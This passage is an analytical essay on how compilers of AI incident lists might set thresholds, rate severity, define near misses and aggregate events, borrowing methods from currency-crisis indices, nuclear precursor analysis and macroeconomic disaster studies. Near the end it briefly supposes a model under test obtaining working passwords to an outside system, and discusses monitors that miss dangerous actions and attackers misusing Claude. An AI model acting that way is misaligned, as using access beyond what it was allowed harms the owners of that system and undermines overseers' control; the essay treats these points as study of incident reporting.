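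One way around this is to calculate the bar from only the previous 36 months, as one of the methods Lestano and Jacobs tested does. But the bar can become very low after a calm spell. When they loosened a version of that method from 2 standard deviations to 1.5, the number of crisis months in Malaysia rose from 31 to 193, nearly half of the months in the data.

A percentile cut-off admits a fixed share of observations, so it cannot show whether things are getting better or worse overall. If every AI incident next year did half as much harm, a cut-off set at the worst tenth would still admit a tenth of them. Culiuc and Park avoid this problem by turning their percentiles into fixed thresholds, so a bad year can have many large depreciations and a good year none.

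All three kinds of cut-off normally produce a yes-or-no list, which leaves out most of what the compiler knew about size. Under Frankel and Rose's rule, a year with a *d* of 24 is left off the list, while years of 26 and 150 get identical entries. A graded scale, like the one Christina Romer and David Romer use for financial distress, preserves more of these differences, but the compiler has to draw several lines instead of one. Where the size is a number, the simplest remedy is to publish it beside the yes or no.

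### Why a high cut-off leaves so little to count

Losses from AI incidents probably range from a great many small ones to a very few enormous ones. A power law is a simple way to describe such a pattern. If *N* events a year cost more than some amount, then the number that cost more than *k* times that amount is

*N* / *k*^*α*

where a smaller exponent *α* means that huge events are relatively more common.

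Suppose that 200 AI incidents a year cost more than $10 million each, and a compiler raises the cut-off 100-fold to $1 billion, a figure that some statutes use alongside 50 people killed or seriously injured. The expected number of events a year falls to 2 (200/100) if *α* is 1, or to 20 (200/10) if *α* is 0.5. A theft at least as large as Binance's $6.3 billion would happen about once every three years if *α* is 1 and about eight times a year if it is 0.5.

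The 200 is invented, and the right exponent for AI losses is unknown. Lestano and Jacobs estimated exponents between 2.4 and 4 for currency pressure, where extreme values are much rarer. With an exponent of 3, doubling the cut-off removes seven-eighths of the events. Their method would also work on a list of dollar losses. It divides each of the *m* largest values by the (*m*+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of the results. That average estimates 1/*α*. With 25 large losses, the standard error would be about a fifth of the estimate, which is rough but might be enough to tell 0.5 from 1.

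With only two expected events a year, random variation hides almost any trend. If the events are independent, about 14% of years will have none. If the rate then doubles to four, there is still a 24% chance of two or fewer events in the following year. With 200 events a year, a doubling would be obvious. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* had too few events to show a trend in direct environmental damage, with only one incident scoring above "negligible".

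A low cut-off therefore gives better statistics, but on events that may have little in common with whatever causes the largest losses. Chatbot errors that cost a few thousand dollars could become rarer while a billion-dollar loss became more likely.

Inflation also makes a fixed dollar cut-off easier to reach every year. If prices rise by 3% a year, they are 34% higher after a decade. With an exponent of 1, 34% more events will then exceed the same cut-off, even if nothing about AI has changed. With an exponent of 0.5, the increase is 16%.

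Growing use of AI can have a larger effect, because it can raise both the number of failures and the cost of each one. Suppose twice as many systems are in use and each serves twice as many customers, so that there are twice as many failures and each costs twice as much. The number of events above the line then rises fourfold if the exponent is 1, and almost threefold if it is 0.5.

It almost always makes sense to adjust the cut-off for inflation, but whether to adjust it for how much AI is used depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether AI systems are getting safer should allow for growth in use, but a government deciding when to step in probably should not, because the public suffers the total harm. Culiuc and Park face a similar problem, since a currency can fall against the dollar because the dollar has risen. They drop an episode if the currency does not fall at least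 10% against the currencies of the country's trading partners at some point in the next two years.

### Where AI compilers draw the line

The AIID has no numerical cut-off. Its editors apply a deliberately low bar, which Atherton and McGregor explain mainly through examples. A corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension, brief damage to someone's reputation or a narrowly avoided collision may all qualify. A user's annoyance or a product's failure to answer does not qualify by itself. The editor has to decide whether the malfunction had a documented bad effect that matters in its own right.

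Atherton and McGregor also list seven kinds of material that editors should normally exclude. Four of them mostly lack a specific event involving AI:

- forecasts and thought experiments
- general criticism of a product or technology
- aggregate claims that nobody can trace to particular events
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or a company connection

The other three exclusions work more like a minimum size. They rule out errors that stay inside testing or private drafts, security demonstrations that nobody has exploited, and routine downtime. An editor can override any of the seven exclusions if a source documents a concrete event that passes the usual tests of cause and harm.

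One consequence is that an event does not qualify for the database just because it affects many people. A chatbot outage that locks out thousands of users for an afternoon is out of scope unless it leads to something worse, while one wrongly suspended account may be an incident. That rule seems right for a collection meant for learning, but it would be a strange way to measure total harm, because small losses to ten million people can add up to a large one.

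The OECD defines two categories above the ordinary AI incident, the "serious AI incident" and the "AI disaster", and uses "serious AI hazard" for dangers that have not yet caused harm. Under its 2024 definitions, a serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, or comparably serious harm of another kind. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. The threshold for a disaster is therefore relative, like a share of GDP. A failure that could overwhelm a small island's hospitals might be manageable in a large country. But the definitions contain no figures, so two officials could disagree about when harm becomes serious.

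The current version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 13 kinds of harm, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the 13, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, come from a scheme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

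The "negligible" rating includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated, so an incident that caused no distress gets the same rating as one that caused distress no journalist asked about. The scale also misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, because the model rates one incident at a time.

### How well raters agree

A graded scale is only useful if different people assign roughly the same grades. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents on the ten original kinds of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was 0.31, only "fair" by a common convention, on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. They agreed more closely, at 0.56, when assigning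 incidents to the risk levels of the EU AI Act.

The sample is tiny, so the true figure for severity could be much higher or lower. Still, these careful readers had the same reports and instructions, and they often disagreed about how much harm had occurred.

The study then compared eight language models with the ratings that the two reviewers settled on after discussion. Several models agreed with those ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for anyone who needs to rate thousands of incidents, but the reviewers' agreement is a low standard. The comparison is also uneven, because discussion had presumably removed some of the reviewers' mistakes from the ratings used to judge the models. Consistency, which does not guarantee accuracy, also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer in repeated runs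 94% of the time on average across all the study's classifications, against 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, had similarly estimated from spot checks that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents were one or two points away from a human's. The gaps were more common for qualitative kinds of harm than for quantitative ones.

Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale, because mild incidents greatly outnumber severe ones. Suppose that 1,000 incidents belong at level 3 and 50 at level 4, and that a rater gets 20% of each group wrong by one level, half of them too high and half too low. Then 100 incidents are wrongly moved up to level 4, while only 10 leave it. The published list has 140 incidents at level 4, nearly three times the true number, and 100 of them do not belong there. Anyone counting severe incidents should therefore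 have a person check each one, even if a model rates the rest.

### Harms without a common unit

CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Tangible harm is easier to detect, so data on it are more consistent and less noisy. But a chronology that counts only tangible harm might omit a woman whose classmates circulate fake nude pictures of her. The main harms to her are distress and loss of dignity, and she may have lost no money and suffered no physical injury.

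The opposite approach is to put everything on one scale, as an older classification on the AI Incident Database did with its rating of overall severity. The "moderate" rating covered events in which people were injured but not killed, or in which financial, property, social or political interests or civil liberties were "materially affected", as well as events in which these things nearly happened. A broken arm, a narrowly avoided broken arm and a wrongful denial of someone's rights could therefore get the same rating. Perhaps they should, but the classification includes no argument for treating them as equally severe.

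Mylius does not compare different kinds of harm, and says that a level for one kind is not meant to be equivalent to the same level for another. That is honest, but it leaves a regulator with 13 separate ratings to weigh when dividing a single budget. Somebody will have to compare unlike harms, and a published formula at least lets other people criticise the weights. Adding the scores also ranks an incident higher if it hurts people in several ways rather than one.

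Adding up the levels is unreliable because they only put severity in order. An incident at level 5 for physical harm and level 1 for the other 12 kinds totals 17. Another at level 3 for four kinds and level 1 for the other nine totals 21, so it ranks higher, although the first was a catastrophe. If the five levels score 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points instead, the totals become 1,000 and 40, and the ranking reverses. Both sets of points keep the levels in order, and the ratings provide no basis for choosing between them.

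Totals also depend on how finely the scheme divides harm. When the tracker went from 10 categories to 13, an incident that caused psychological harm could score in a new category, even though the harm was no greater.

Dividing each type of harm by its standard deviation, as economists do with the components of a currency index, would not help, because it would give the most weight to whichever type varies least. If only one incident in the database has done noticeable environmental damage, the standard deviation for that category is tiny, and that incident could outrank a fatal crash. The method works tolerably for a currency index because reserves and interest rates are both signs of the same pressure.

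A compiler could use an incident's highest rating in any category as its overall severity instead of adding the ratings together. Zeros in other categories then wouldn't dilute a catastrophic rating, but this method ignores how many categories were affected and still treats level 4 for privacy as equal to level 4 for physical harm. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose AI Harmonics, a measure that uses only the order of severity levels and so needs no precise numerical estimates. This avoids treating the levels as exact quantities, but no method can determine from their order alone how much distress is as bad as a broken arm.

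For most purposes it is better to keep the ratings separate and set a cut-off for each kind of harm, so that an event qualifies if it passes any one cut-off. Anyone who needs a single total should publish the weights and show whether different weights would change the ranking.

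## Defining a catastrophe that nearly happened

Severity scales rate harm that has happened, so they are little help with a near-catastrophe, which may have hurt nobody. A near-catastrophe is alarming because of an outcome that did not occur. A compiler therefore needs a rule about what would have happened if something had gone differently, and the rule has to limit how much may differ. Without that limit, almost every car journey would count as a near miss. A car that stops a metre short of a pedestrian would have hit her if its brakes had been slightly worn, but a car that drives over an empty crossing would also have hit her if she had left home ten minutes earlier.

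To define a near-catastrophe, economists who study currencies measure how hard a government had to work to prevent the bad outcome. Nuclear engineers estimate how likely the bad outcome was, given what had already gone wrong.

### Currencies that survived an attack

When a government promises to fix its currency's value against another, speculators who doubt the promise may sell the currency in huge quantities. The central bank can buy it back with its reserves of foreign money, or raise interest rates to give people more reason to hold it. If the defence works, the exchange rate hardly moves, and a rule like Frankel and Rose's, which uses only exchange rates, does not count the attack.

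Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1994), in *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, counted the defence as well as the fall. Their index is an early version of the one that Lestano and Jacobs later tested:

pressure = Δ*e* + 7Δ*i* − 0.08Δ*r*

Here Δ*e* is the month's percentage change in the price of a German mark, Δ*i* is the change in the country's short-term interest rate relative to Germany's, and Δ*r* is the percentage change in its reserves, also relative to Germany's. A month counts as a crisis if the pressure is far enough above average. The cut-off was 1.5 standard deviations for the published list of crises and 3 for most of the statistical tests.

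The list has 19 entries and covers the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), in which governments kept their currencies within narrow bands against one another. The table shows, in rounded figures, what each part of the formula contributed to four entries.

| Currency and month | Exchange rate | Interest rates | Reserves | Total pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish punt, November 1992 | −0.3 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 18.7 |
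| Italian lira, September 1992 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 10.7 | 18.4 |
| French franc, September 1992 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Irish punt, August 1986 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.8 |

In September 1992 the franc lost only 0.2% against the mark, a fall that would normally attract little attention. But France's reserves fell so steeply relative to Germany's that the month scored 14.9, nearly four times as much as the lowest entry on the list. The lira, which speculators drove out of the ERM that month, scored only about a quarter more than the franc. Ireland's score two months later was the highest of all, almost entirely because of interest rates, even though the punt rose slightly.

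Including the failed attacks changed what the data seemed to show about causes. Eichengreen and colleagues found that inflation and money growth were higher, and trade balances weaker, before official changes within the ERM, such as devaluations, than in calm periods. This fits the traditional view that careless governments bring currency trouble on themselves. But before attacks, most of these differences disappeared, and inflation and money growth were, if anything, lower than usual. For currencies outside the ERM the pattern was roughly the reverse, with signs of careless policy before attacks but not before official changes. A researcher with only a list of official changes could easily have misjudged what attracts speculators, for both groups of currencies.

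### Objections to the index

The weights of 7 and 0.08 make each part of the index about equally volatile, a solution Eichengreen and colleagues call "intuitive if arbitrary". Ideally we would know how far the franc would have fallen if France had kept its reserves, but we can't work that out from the usual volatility of reserves.

The index's weights should come from economic theory, but models that link exchange rates to reserves and interest rates have performed badly. Even someone who trusts such a model can add the same terms to both sides of its equation and get a different index. Goldberg and Krogstrup have since derived an index from theories of international payments and investors' portfolios, which at least gives the weights a rationale.

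It is unclear how much the weights matter. Doubling the weight on reserves made little difference when Eichengreen and colleagues compared crises with calm periods. Yet Pontines and Siregar (2008), in *Fundamental pitfalls of exchange market pressure-based approaches to identification of currency crises*, found that the crises identified by three such indices were highly sensitive to the weights and to the statistical assumptions behind the cut-off. Both findings could be right, since an average over many crises can stay the same even when different episodes are counted as crises. But the second finding makes it harder to judge whether a particular country nearly had a crisis. For example, doubling the weight on reserves would raise France's score for September 1992 to about 27 and Ireland's for November to only about 21, reversing their order.

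The parts of the index can also cancel each other out. Lestano and Jacobs describe the economist Zhang's objection that money may flow back into a country after a successful attack on its currency. Reserves then rise and interest rates fall, which offsets the currency's fall in the index. A currency can also fall because its government chose to devalue it. The punt's score for August 1986 came almost entirely from a devaluation, which Ireland made to encourage exports, according to the appendix to the 1994 paper.

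Other defences don't appear in the figures. A central bank can borrow foreign currency instead of selling its own, or beat off an attack in a few days, so that the monthly averages barely change. It can also push the government into austerity, as the NBER's *The Empirics of Currency and Banking Crises* notes, which the formula doesn't include. Help for one currency can also look like an attack on another. German support for the lira in September 1992 raised Germany's reserves, which made Dutch reserves seem to shrink by comparison. When the index gave reserves a high weight, it wrongly showed an attack on the guilder.

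Better data would fix several of these problems. In 1994 central banks rarely released detailed records of their purchases and sales. Eichengreen and Naef later assembled new data of this kind for the 1992–93 crisis and used them to build a daily index.

Frankel and Rose excluded failed attacks. According to Lestano and Jacobs, Frankel and Rose thought reserves were too rough a guide to what governments were doing, and doubted that most developing countries defended their currencies in the standard way. This is a reasonable choice for their sample, but it means their list includes crashes and no near-crashes.

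### Banking crises that almost qualified

Laeven and Valencia took a much simpler approach. Their 2013 list has 147 banking crises, 13 of which they label "borderline" because each almost met their definition. Eight date from 2008: France, Hungary, Italy, Portugal, Russia, Slovenia, Sweden and Switzerland. Each took two of the listed measures to support its banks, one short of the required three. The other five are the United States in 1988, Brazil in 1990, Argentina in 1995, the Czech Republic in 1996 and the Philippines in 1997.

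The label is useful because it shows which entries depend on the exact cut-off. Readers have to notice it, though, because the total is 134 without the borderline cases.

But a borderline crisis is one that nearly met a definition, which doesn't mean it nearly became a disaster. Sweden's two measures might have prevented a collapse or guarded against one that was never likely, and either case would produce the same entry. A compiler of AI incidents could easily copy the borderline label, and probably should, but the label would not identify near-catastrophes.

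### Nuclear accident precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core if more things had gone wrong. The programme's analysts estimate how likely those further failures were.

They use two versions of this probability. If something happens that the plant must respond to, such as a power cut, they calculate the chance of core damage given that event. If they discover that safety equipment was broken, they calculate how much the chance of core damage rose over the time it was out of order. The threshold for a precursor is one in a million, and the NRC calls a precursor "significant" at one in a thousand.

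Consider an imaginary plant that loses its outside electricity supply. It has three emergency generators, and the core suffers damage only if all three fail. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/125,000

The power cut is therefore above the basic threshold, even if all three generators start. If one generator is away for repair, the chance rises to 1 in 2,500. If all three are available but share a fuel supply, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that contaminated fuel stops them all, the same uneventful power cut becomes a "significant" precursor, about 125 times as dangerous as in the first calculation. An analyst who forgot about the fuel could not detect the mistake from the event itself.

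A power cut of this kind occurred at the South Texas Project on July 24, 2024, when Unit 1 lost its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically, and emergency generators and backup water pumps started. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, estimates the chance of core damage at 4 in a million and lists the event as a precursor.

Four months earlier, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had caught fire. The reactor shut down, part of the plant lost outside power, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. The estimated chance of core damage was 6 in a million, higher than at South Texas, but the fire does not qualify as a precursor. For events like these, the threshold is the greater of one in a million and the chance of core damage after a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling. At Waterford, the chance of core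 damage after such a loss is 18 in a million, so that is the threshold. A plant that copes less well without normal cooling can therefore have a more lenient threshold. This is a bit odd, since the programme's main aim, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), was to assess the risk from all operating plants together.

The analysts discard most of the events they review. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the programme identified ten precursors for the year, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report. At Watts Bar, an operator shut the wrong valve while the other half of the same cooling system was out for maintenance, so neither half was available. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the added risk was too small for the event to count as a precursor. At Dresden, a routine check found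 air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system, but a contractor concluded that the system would still have worked, so that was not a precursor either.

Giving each event a probability also makes it possible to add up the probabilities. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would mostly reflect the other 72, which together account for about 35%.

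These estimates depend on a good model of the plant. The regulator knows which pumps, valves and generators each reactor has, and operators have been reporting failures for decades. Even so, nobody can check an estimate of 4 in a million against experience, because that would take hundreds of thousands of similar power cuts. The larger estimates are easier to check in principle, but there are few of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had an estimated probability above one in a million, 26 above one in a thousand, and three above one in ten. The estimates are probably more reliable for ranking events than as literal odds.

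### When a safeguard works as designed

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines near misses without using probabilities. Atherton and McGregor require that the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and that some outside factor stopped it. A built-in safeguard that worked does not normally count as an outside factor.

One of their examples is a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. This counts as near harm because the worker prevented an injury. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count. By the same logic, the South Texas power cut probably wouldn't count, because the backup generators and pumps were part of the plant and started when they should have.

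The AIID's rule has good practical reasons behind it. A popular chatbot may refuse thousands of dangerous requests a day, and a database that recorded each one would soon consist mostly of refusals. It would also make a company with strong safeguards look worse than a company with none. An outside rescue is also usually more worrying than an internal one, because it may have depended on luck.

Demands on safeguards are worth recording because safeguards sometimes fail. If robots need an emergency stop *D* times a year, and the stop fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures per year is *D* × *p*. If the stop fails once in 10,000 times, we should expect about one failure a century with 100 emergency stops a year, and one a year with 10,000. The AIID's rule would leave out nearly all of these stops, so its records would give little warning of the increase.

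The rule is also hard to apply because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include the people who operate it. If a self-driving car heads for a cyclist and the safety driver brakes, the driver could count as either an outside factor or a built-in safeguard. A company that employs safety drivers for this purpose could argue that they are a safeguard. The event would then be excluded, though it seems worth recording either way.

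A compromise is to publish the number of routine demands on each safeguard and write a separate entry only when few safeguards were left. The nuclear programme similarly reduces 165 event reports to nine precursors.

### Getting people to report near misses

Somebody still has to report the event. A near miss has no victim to complain or sue, and often the only witnesses are the people who made the mistake.

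In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined reporting in nine American safety-critical industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare. They define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether or not an outside rescue prevented it. They found that the same system is rarely used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who expect a fine don't report their mistakes.

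Aviation separates the collection of safety reports from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. Wei and Heim also suggest that a regulator may be reluctant to collect reports that make it look bad, a problem that an outside agency largely avoids.

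A confidential system like this is excellent for learning about near misses but less useful for counting them, because the number of reports depends on how many people choose to submit one.

### What AI has in place of reserves

Reserves are good evidence of an attack because a central bank counts them regularly, whether or not anything is wrong, and using them is costly. An AI developer could count the actions its monitors block, the accounts it closes, or its emergency withdrawals of new models. Blocked actions are the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret, because a developer that makes its monitors stricter will block more actions even if the danger has not increased. Emergency withdrawals are rarer and more informative, since the developer loses money and some of its reputation each time.

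An AI equivalent of core-damage probability is harder to develop because there is no agreed list of the steps between an AI failure and a catastrophe, let alone a failure rate for each step. The method might still work for narrow systems. Suppose an AI agent tries to send $50 million to a fraudster, the automatic check misses it, and an employee notices. If employees catch 95% of such payments in tests, the chance of losing the money was 1 in 20.

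When even a rough probability cannot be estimated, the compiler of a chronology could name the feared outcome and record which safeguards failed and which remained. An event would qualify as a near-catastrophe if only one independent safeguard remained to prevent that outcome. Independence matters because three monitors built on the same AI model may all miss the same problem, just as three generators may all fail if they share a tank of bad fuel.

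Recording what stopped the harm helps to identify near misses. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model in attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, and that a few attempts had succeeded. The successful attempts were clearly incidents. Whether the failed ones were near misses under the AIID's rule depends on whether they were stopped by an outside factor, such as the target's own security, or by a built-in safeguard, such as a refusal by Claude.

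Other cases would be more like broken safety equipment. For example, a developer might discover that its monitors have been missing some kinds of dangerous action, although no harm has followed. The AIID would probably treat this as an "issue" at most, because no rescue took place. A nuclear analyst would ask how long the monitors had been unreliable and what else they could have missed in that time. The developer might find the first answer in its own records, but it would need something like the nuclear regulator's model of a plant to find the second.

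Outsiders know about the attempts to misuse Claude because Anthropic chose to disclose them. They may never hear about other cases, especially those involving unreleased models. Suppose a model under test obtained working passwords to an outside system, and an engineer cancelled them just in time. The engineer would have acted much like the worker who cut the robot's power. But an AIID editor would probably never hear of the event, and might exclude it as an error that stayed inside testing. Some laws now require developers to report certain dangers before any harm occurs, which may bring a few such cases to light. Until then, outsiders who see no near-catastrophes at an AI company can't conclude that there were none, just as an economist who can see the exchange rate but not the reserves can miss a failed attack on a currency.

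## Counting one event or many

Attackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. The compiler of an incident list could count this as one campaign, about 30 attempted break-ins or a few successful ones. All three descriptions are accurate, so the compiler needs an aggregation rule to choose between them. The rule affects how many events the list contains and how severe each one looks.

### Adding up a fall that takes years

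Economic disasters rarely fit into a single calendar year. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, therefore measure each one from its peak to its trough:

1. They take a country's yearly figures for output or consumption per person, after inflation.
2. They find a peak, where a fall begins, and the trough where it ends.
3. They calculate the total fall from peak to trough, however many years it took.
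4. They keep the episode if the total is at least 10%.

Suppose consumption falls by 4% a year for three years. If it starts at 100, it drops to 96, then to about 92.2, then to about 88.5. The total fall is

1 − 0.96³ = 0.115

or 11.5%. That is one disaster, although no single year comes close to 10%.

The United States has two consumption disasters on the list, and both built up over several years. Between 1917 and 1921, consumption per person fell by 2.6%, 3.7%, 4.6% and 6.4% in successive years, or about 16% in all. Between 1929 and 1933, during the Great Depression, it fell by 6.4%, 3.9%, 9.5% and 2.8%, or about 21% in all. Applying the 10% threshold to one year at a time would miss both disasters.

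| | Consumption | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 24 | 36 |
| Disasters | 95 | 152 |
| Average fall | 21.9% | 20.7% |
| Average length | 3.6 years | 3.5 years |

The choice of unit also affects how common disasters seem. The 95 consumption disasters take up 343 of the 2,963 years in the data, counting each country's years separately. Barro and Ursúa divide 95 by the other 2,620 years, which gives a 3.6% chance per year that a disaster begins. But a randomly chosen year has an 11.6% chance of falling within a disaster.

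A mechanical rule like this produces some odd entries. American output fell by 16% between 1944 and 1947, which qualifies as a disaster, but it fell mostly because a wartime boom had ended. The economist Olivier Blanchard, in a comment printed with the paper, remarked that people at the time might have been surprised to hear this called a disaster. Barro and Ursúa also measured falls in a smoothed trend, which gives less weight to short slumps and to falls that only reverse a temporary rise. This cut the number of consumption disasters from 95 to 43 and the number of output disasters from 152 to 70.

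### When a total is treated as a single shock

Other economists mostly objected to how Barro and Ursúa used the totals to explain the high returns on shares. The gap between shares and safe short-term government debt has been about 5 percentage points a year, after allowing for company borrowing. In Barro and Ursúa's model, the fear of disasters adds this much to the yearly return that investors demand from shares:

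*p* × the average of *b*[(1 − *b*)^−*γ* − 1]

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *b* is the size of the fall and *γ* measures how strongly people dislike risk. Economists commonly consider a *γ* of up to about 10 reasonable. Barro and Ursúa roughly matched the historical gap with a *γ* of 3.5.

The model assumes that the whole fall happens at once, which matters because the formula gives disproportionate weight to large falls. With a *γ* of 3.5, the expression after "average of" is 0.062 for one fall of 11.5%, but only 0.006 for a fall of 4%, or 0.018 for three of them. Treating the three falls as one shock therefore more than triples their effect.

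George Constantinides made this objection in another comment printed with Barro and Ursúa's paper. He calculated that an average disaster, spread over its actual length, is a fall of about 7.2% a year. Using that figure instead of 21.9% cut the extra return on shares from 3.5% a year to 0.25%.

That comparison overstates the problem. Constantinides used the same probability in both calculations, the roughly 12% chance that a given year falls within a disaster. The calculation for one-year disasters should instead use the 3.6% chance that a disaster begins in a given year, which reduces the 3.5% to about 1.1%. His basic point still holds, because 1.1% is more than four times 0.25%.

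Ghosh and Julliard (2012), in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, tested the same assumption using data on real disasters. They took American data from 1929 to 2009, removed the Great Depression, added 58 disasters from around the world in which both the economy and share prices had collapsed, and varied how often disasters occurred. If each disaster happened within one year, a 1.7% yearly chance of disaster could explain the returns on shares with a *γ* of about 4. When they spread each disaster over the years it actually lasted, the required *γ* rose to the mid-twenties. For *γ* to fall back to 4, a disaster would have to begin every 6.6 years.

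Barro and Ursúa then worked with Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson on a model that dropped the one-year assumption. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) estimates that a country in a disaster has an 83.5% chance of still being in it the next year, so disasters last about six years on average. Consumption falls by about 30%, but roughly half of the loss is later recovered. The *γ* needed to explain the returns on shares rises to 6.4. With that *γ*, a version of the model in which disasters are instant and permanent would predict an extra return ten times as large.

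An article from CEPR, a network of economists, shows how much each change mattered in an early version of the model.

| How the model treats disasters | *γ* needed |
|---|---|
| Instant and permanent | About 3 |
| Lasting several years, permanent | 4.5 |
| Lasting several years, about half reversed | About 6.5 |

Allowing for recovery therefore made a slightly larger difference than spreading out the fall.

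A *γ* of 6.4 is much easier to believe than one in the mid-twenties, but it depends on Nakamura and colleagues' disputed assumption that people are quite willing to shift their spending from one year to another. Some economists estimate that this willingness is close to zero. With a low value, share prices in the model rise when a disaster begins, whereas they usually fall. The disaster explanation therefore still holds in a weaker form, and both sides now agree that treating a long fall as a one-year shock exaggerates its effect.

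Compilers of AI incident lists could make the same mistake by recording only total losses. Suppose one AI-assisted fraud costs a bank $1 million a month for three years, and another costs it $36 million in an afternoon. The totals would be identical, although the bank might absorb the first loss from its ordinary income and be ruined by the second. If a compiler merges losses into one event, the entry should include the period over which they occurred and how much the victim recovered.

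### Where one disaster ends and the next begins

Measuring declines from peak to trough can still produce several disasters within a few years. Barro and Ursúa list Swiss consumption disasters with troughs in 1883, 1886 and 1888, each a fall of 14% to 16%. Output fell by 6.5% in the first but by only 0.3% in the other two. Some of these falls in consumption may be errors in the data, because Barro and Ursúa reconstructed early Swiss consumption from the quantities of particular goods.

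South Korea has three disasters on their list. The first two have troughs in 1945 and 1952, and consumption fell by almost 40% in each. Nakamura and colleagues merge these two into one episode, from 1940 to 1960, because their method could not separate the Second World War from the Korean War. They estimate the probability that each year belonged to a disaster, and define an episode as a run of years in which every probability is above 10% and the probabilities add up to more than 100%. Six years at 20% each would therefore count as an episode, even though each year on its own was probably normal. They report few borderline cases and count 53 episodes in data that start in 1890 or later.

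A simpler solution is a gap rule, also called a window, which sets a minimum time between events. Frankel and Rose leave out currency crashes that come within three years of another crash, to avoid counting one long depreciation several times.

A rule like theirs, which drops crashes that come too soon after an earlier one, can work in two ways. Suppose a currency crashes in 1980, 1982 and 1984. If the compiler measures from the last crash on the list, the 1982 crash is dropped but the 1984 crash stays, because it came four years after 1980. If the compiler measures from the last crash of any kind, the 1984 crash is also dropped, because it came only two years after 1982. Both methods leave out the 1982 crash, even if it was a new crisis with a new cause.

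Disasters can also be linked across countries. Barro and Ursúa count each country separately, so the Second World War accounts for 23 consumption disasters in the 35 countries they examined. In the discussion printed with their paper, Lawrence Summers doubted that such closely linked cases added much information. He compared counting them separately to treating North and South Carolina as separate observations in American data.

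Nakamura and colleagues deal with this by letting a single world disaster hit many countries. They estimate a 3.7% chance each year that a world disaster begins, and a 62% chance that it hits any given country. In a year when no world disaster begins, they estimate that a country has a 0.6% chance of entering a disaster on its own.

AI incidents can be linked in the same way. If 23 companies use the same model and a faulty update makes it give dangerous advice, a database might record 23 incidents. Those entries would help show who was harmed, but a researcher who treated them as 23 independent failures would badly overestimate how often updates go wrong.

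### Reports, incidents, variants and campaigns

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a category called a "variant", which falls between another report of an old incident and a new incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced it in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because they expected generative AI to cause a huge increase in incidents. They also wanted to collect many examples of inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could use them to test their systems.

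Under the current rules set out by Atherton and McGregor, a variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Suppose a lawyer files court decisions invented by a legal research tool, and a month later another lawyer using the same tool does so too. The second event could be a variant of the first. If nobody knows which tool the second lawyer used, the editor should usually link the two as related incidents instead.

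Editors can still give a repeated event its own incident record if merging it would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. That makes sense for a database that people use to look up cases, but the number of incidents then depends partly on what an editor finds worth separating.

Under the October 2026 edition of the guide, a coordinated campaign can be one incident if it is a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if it has an independently useful date, victim, location, mechanism, consequence or response. Editors link the two records, and the same article can support both. Editors should not create a record for every post, image, transaction or target.

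Under this rule, the attacks that used Claude could have one record for the campaign and another for a particularly damaging break-in. Someone investigating that break-in could find it easily, but anyone adding up the records would count it twice.

### Small failures that add up to a large one

A law can also combine small events to see whether they amount to a large one. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to report major incidents involving their computer systems. Under its detailed rules, incidents that are too small to be major individually count as one major incident if

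- they happened at least twice within six months,
- they have the same apparent root cause, and
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms have to check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

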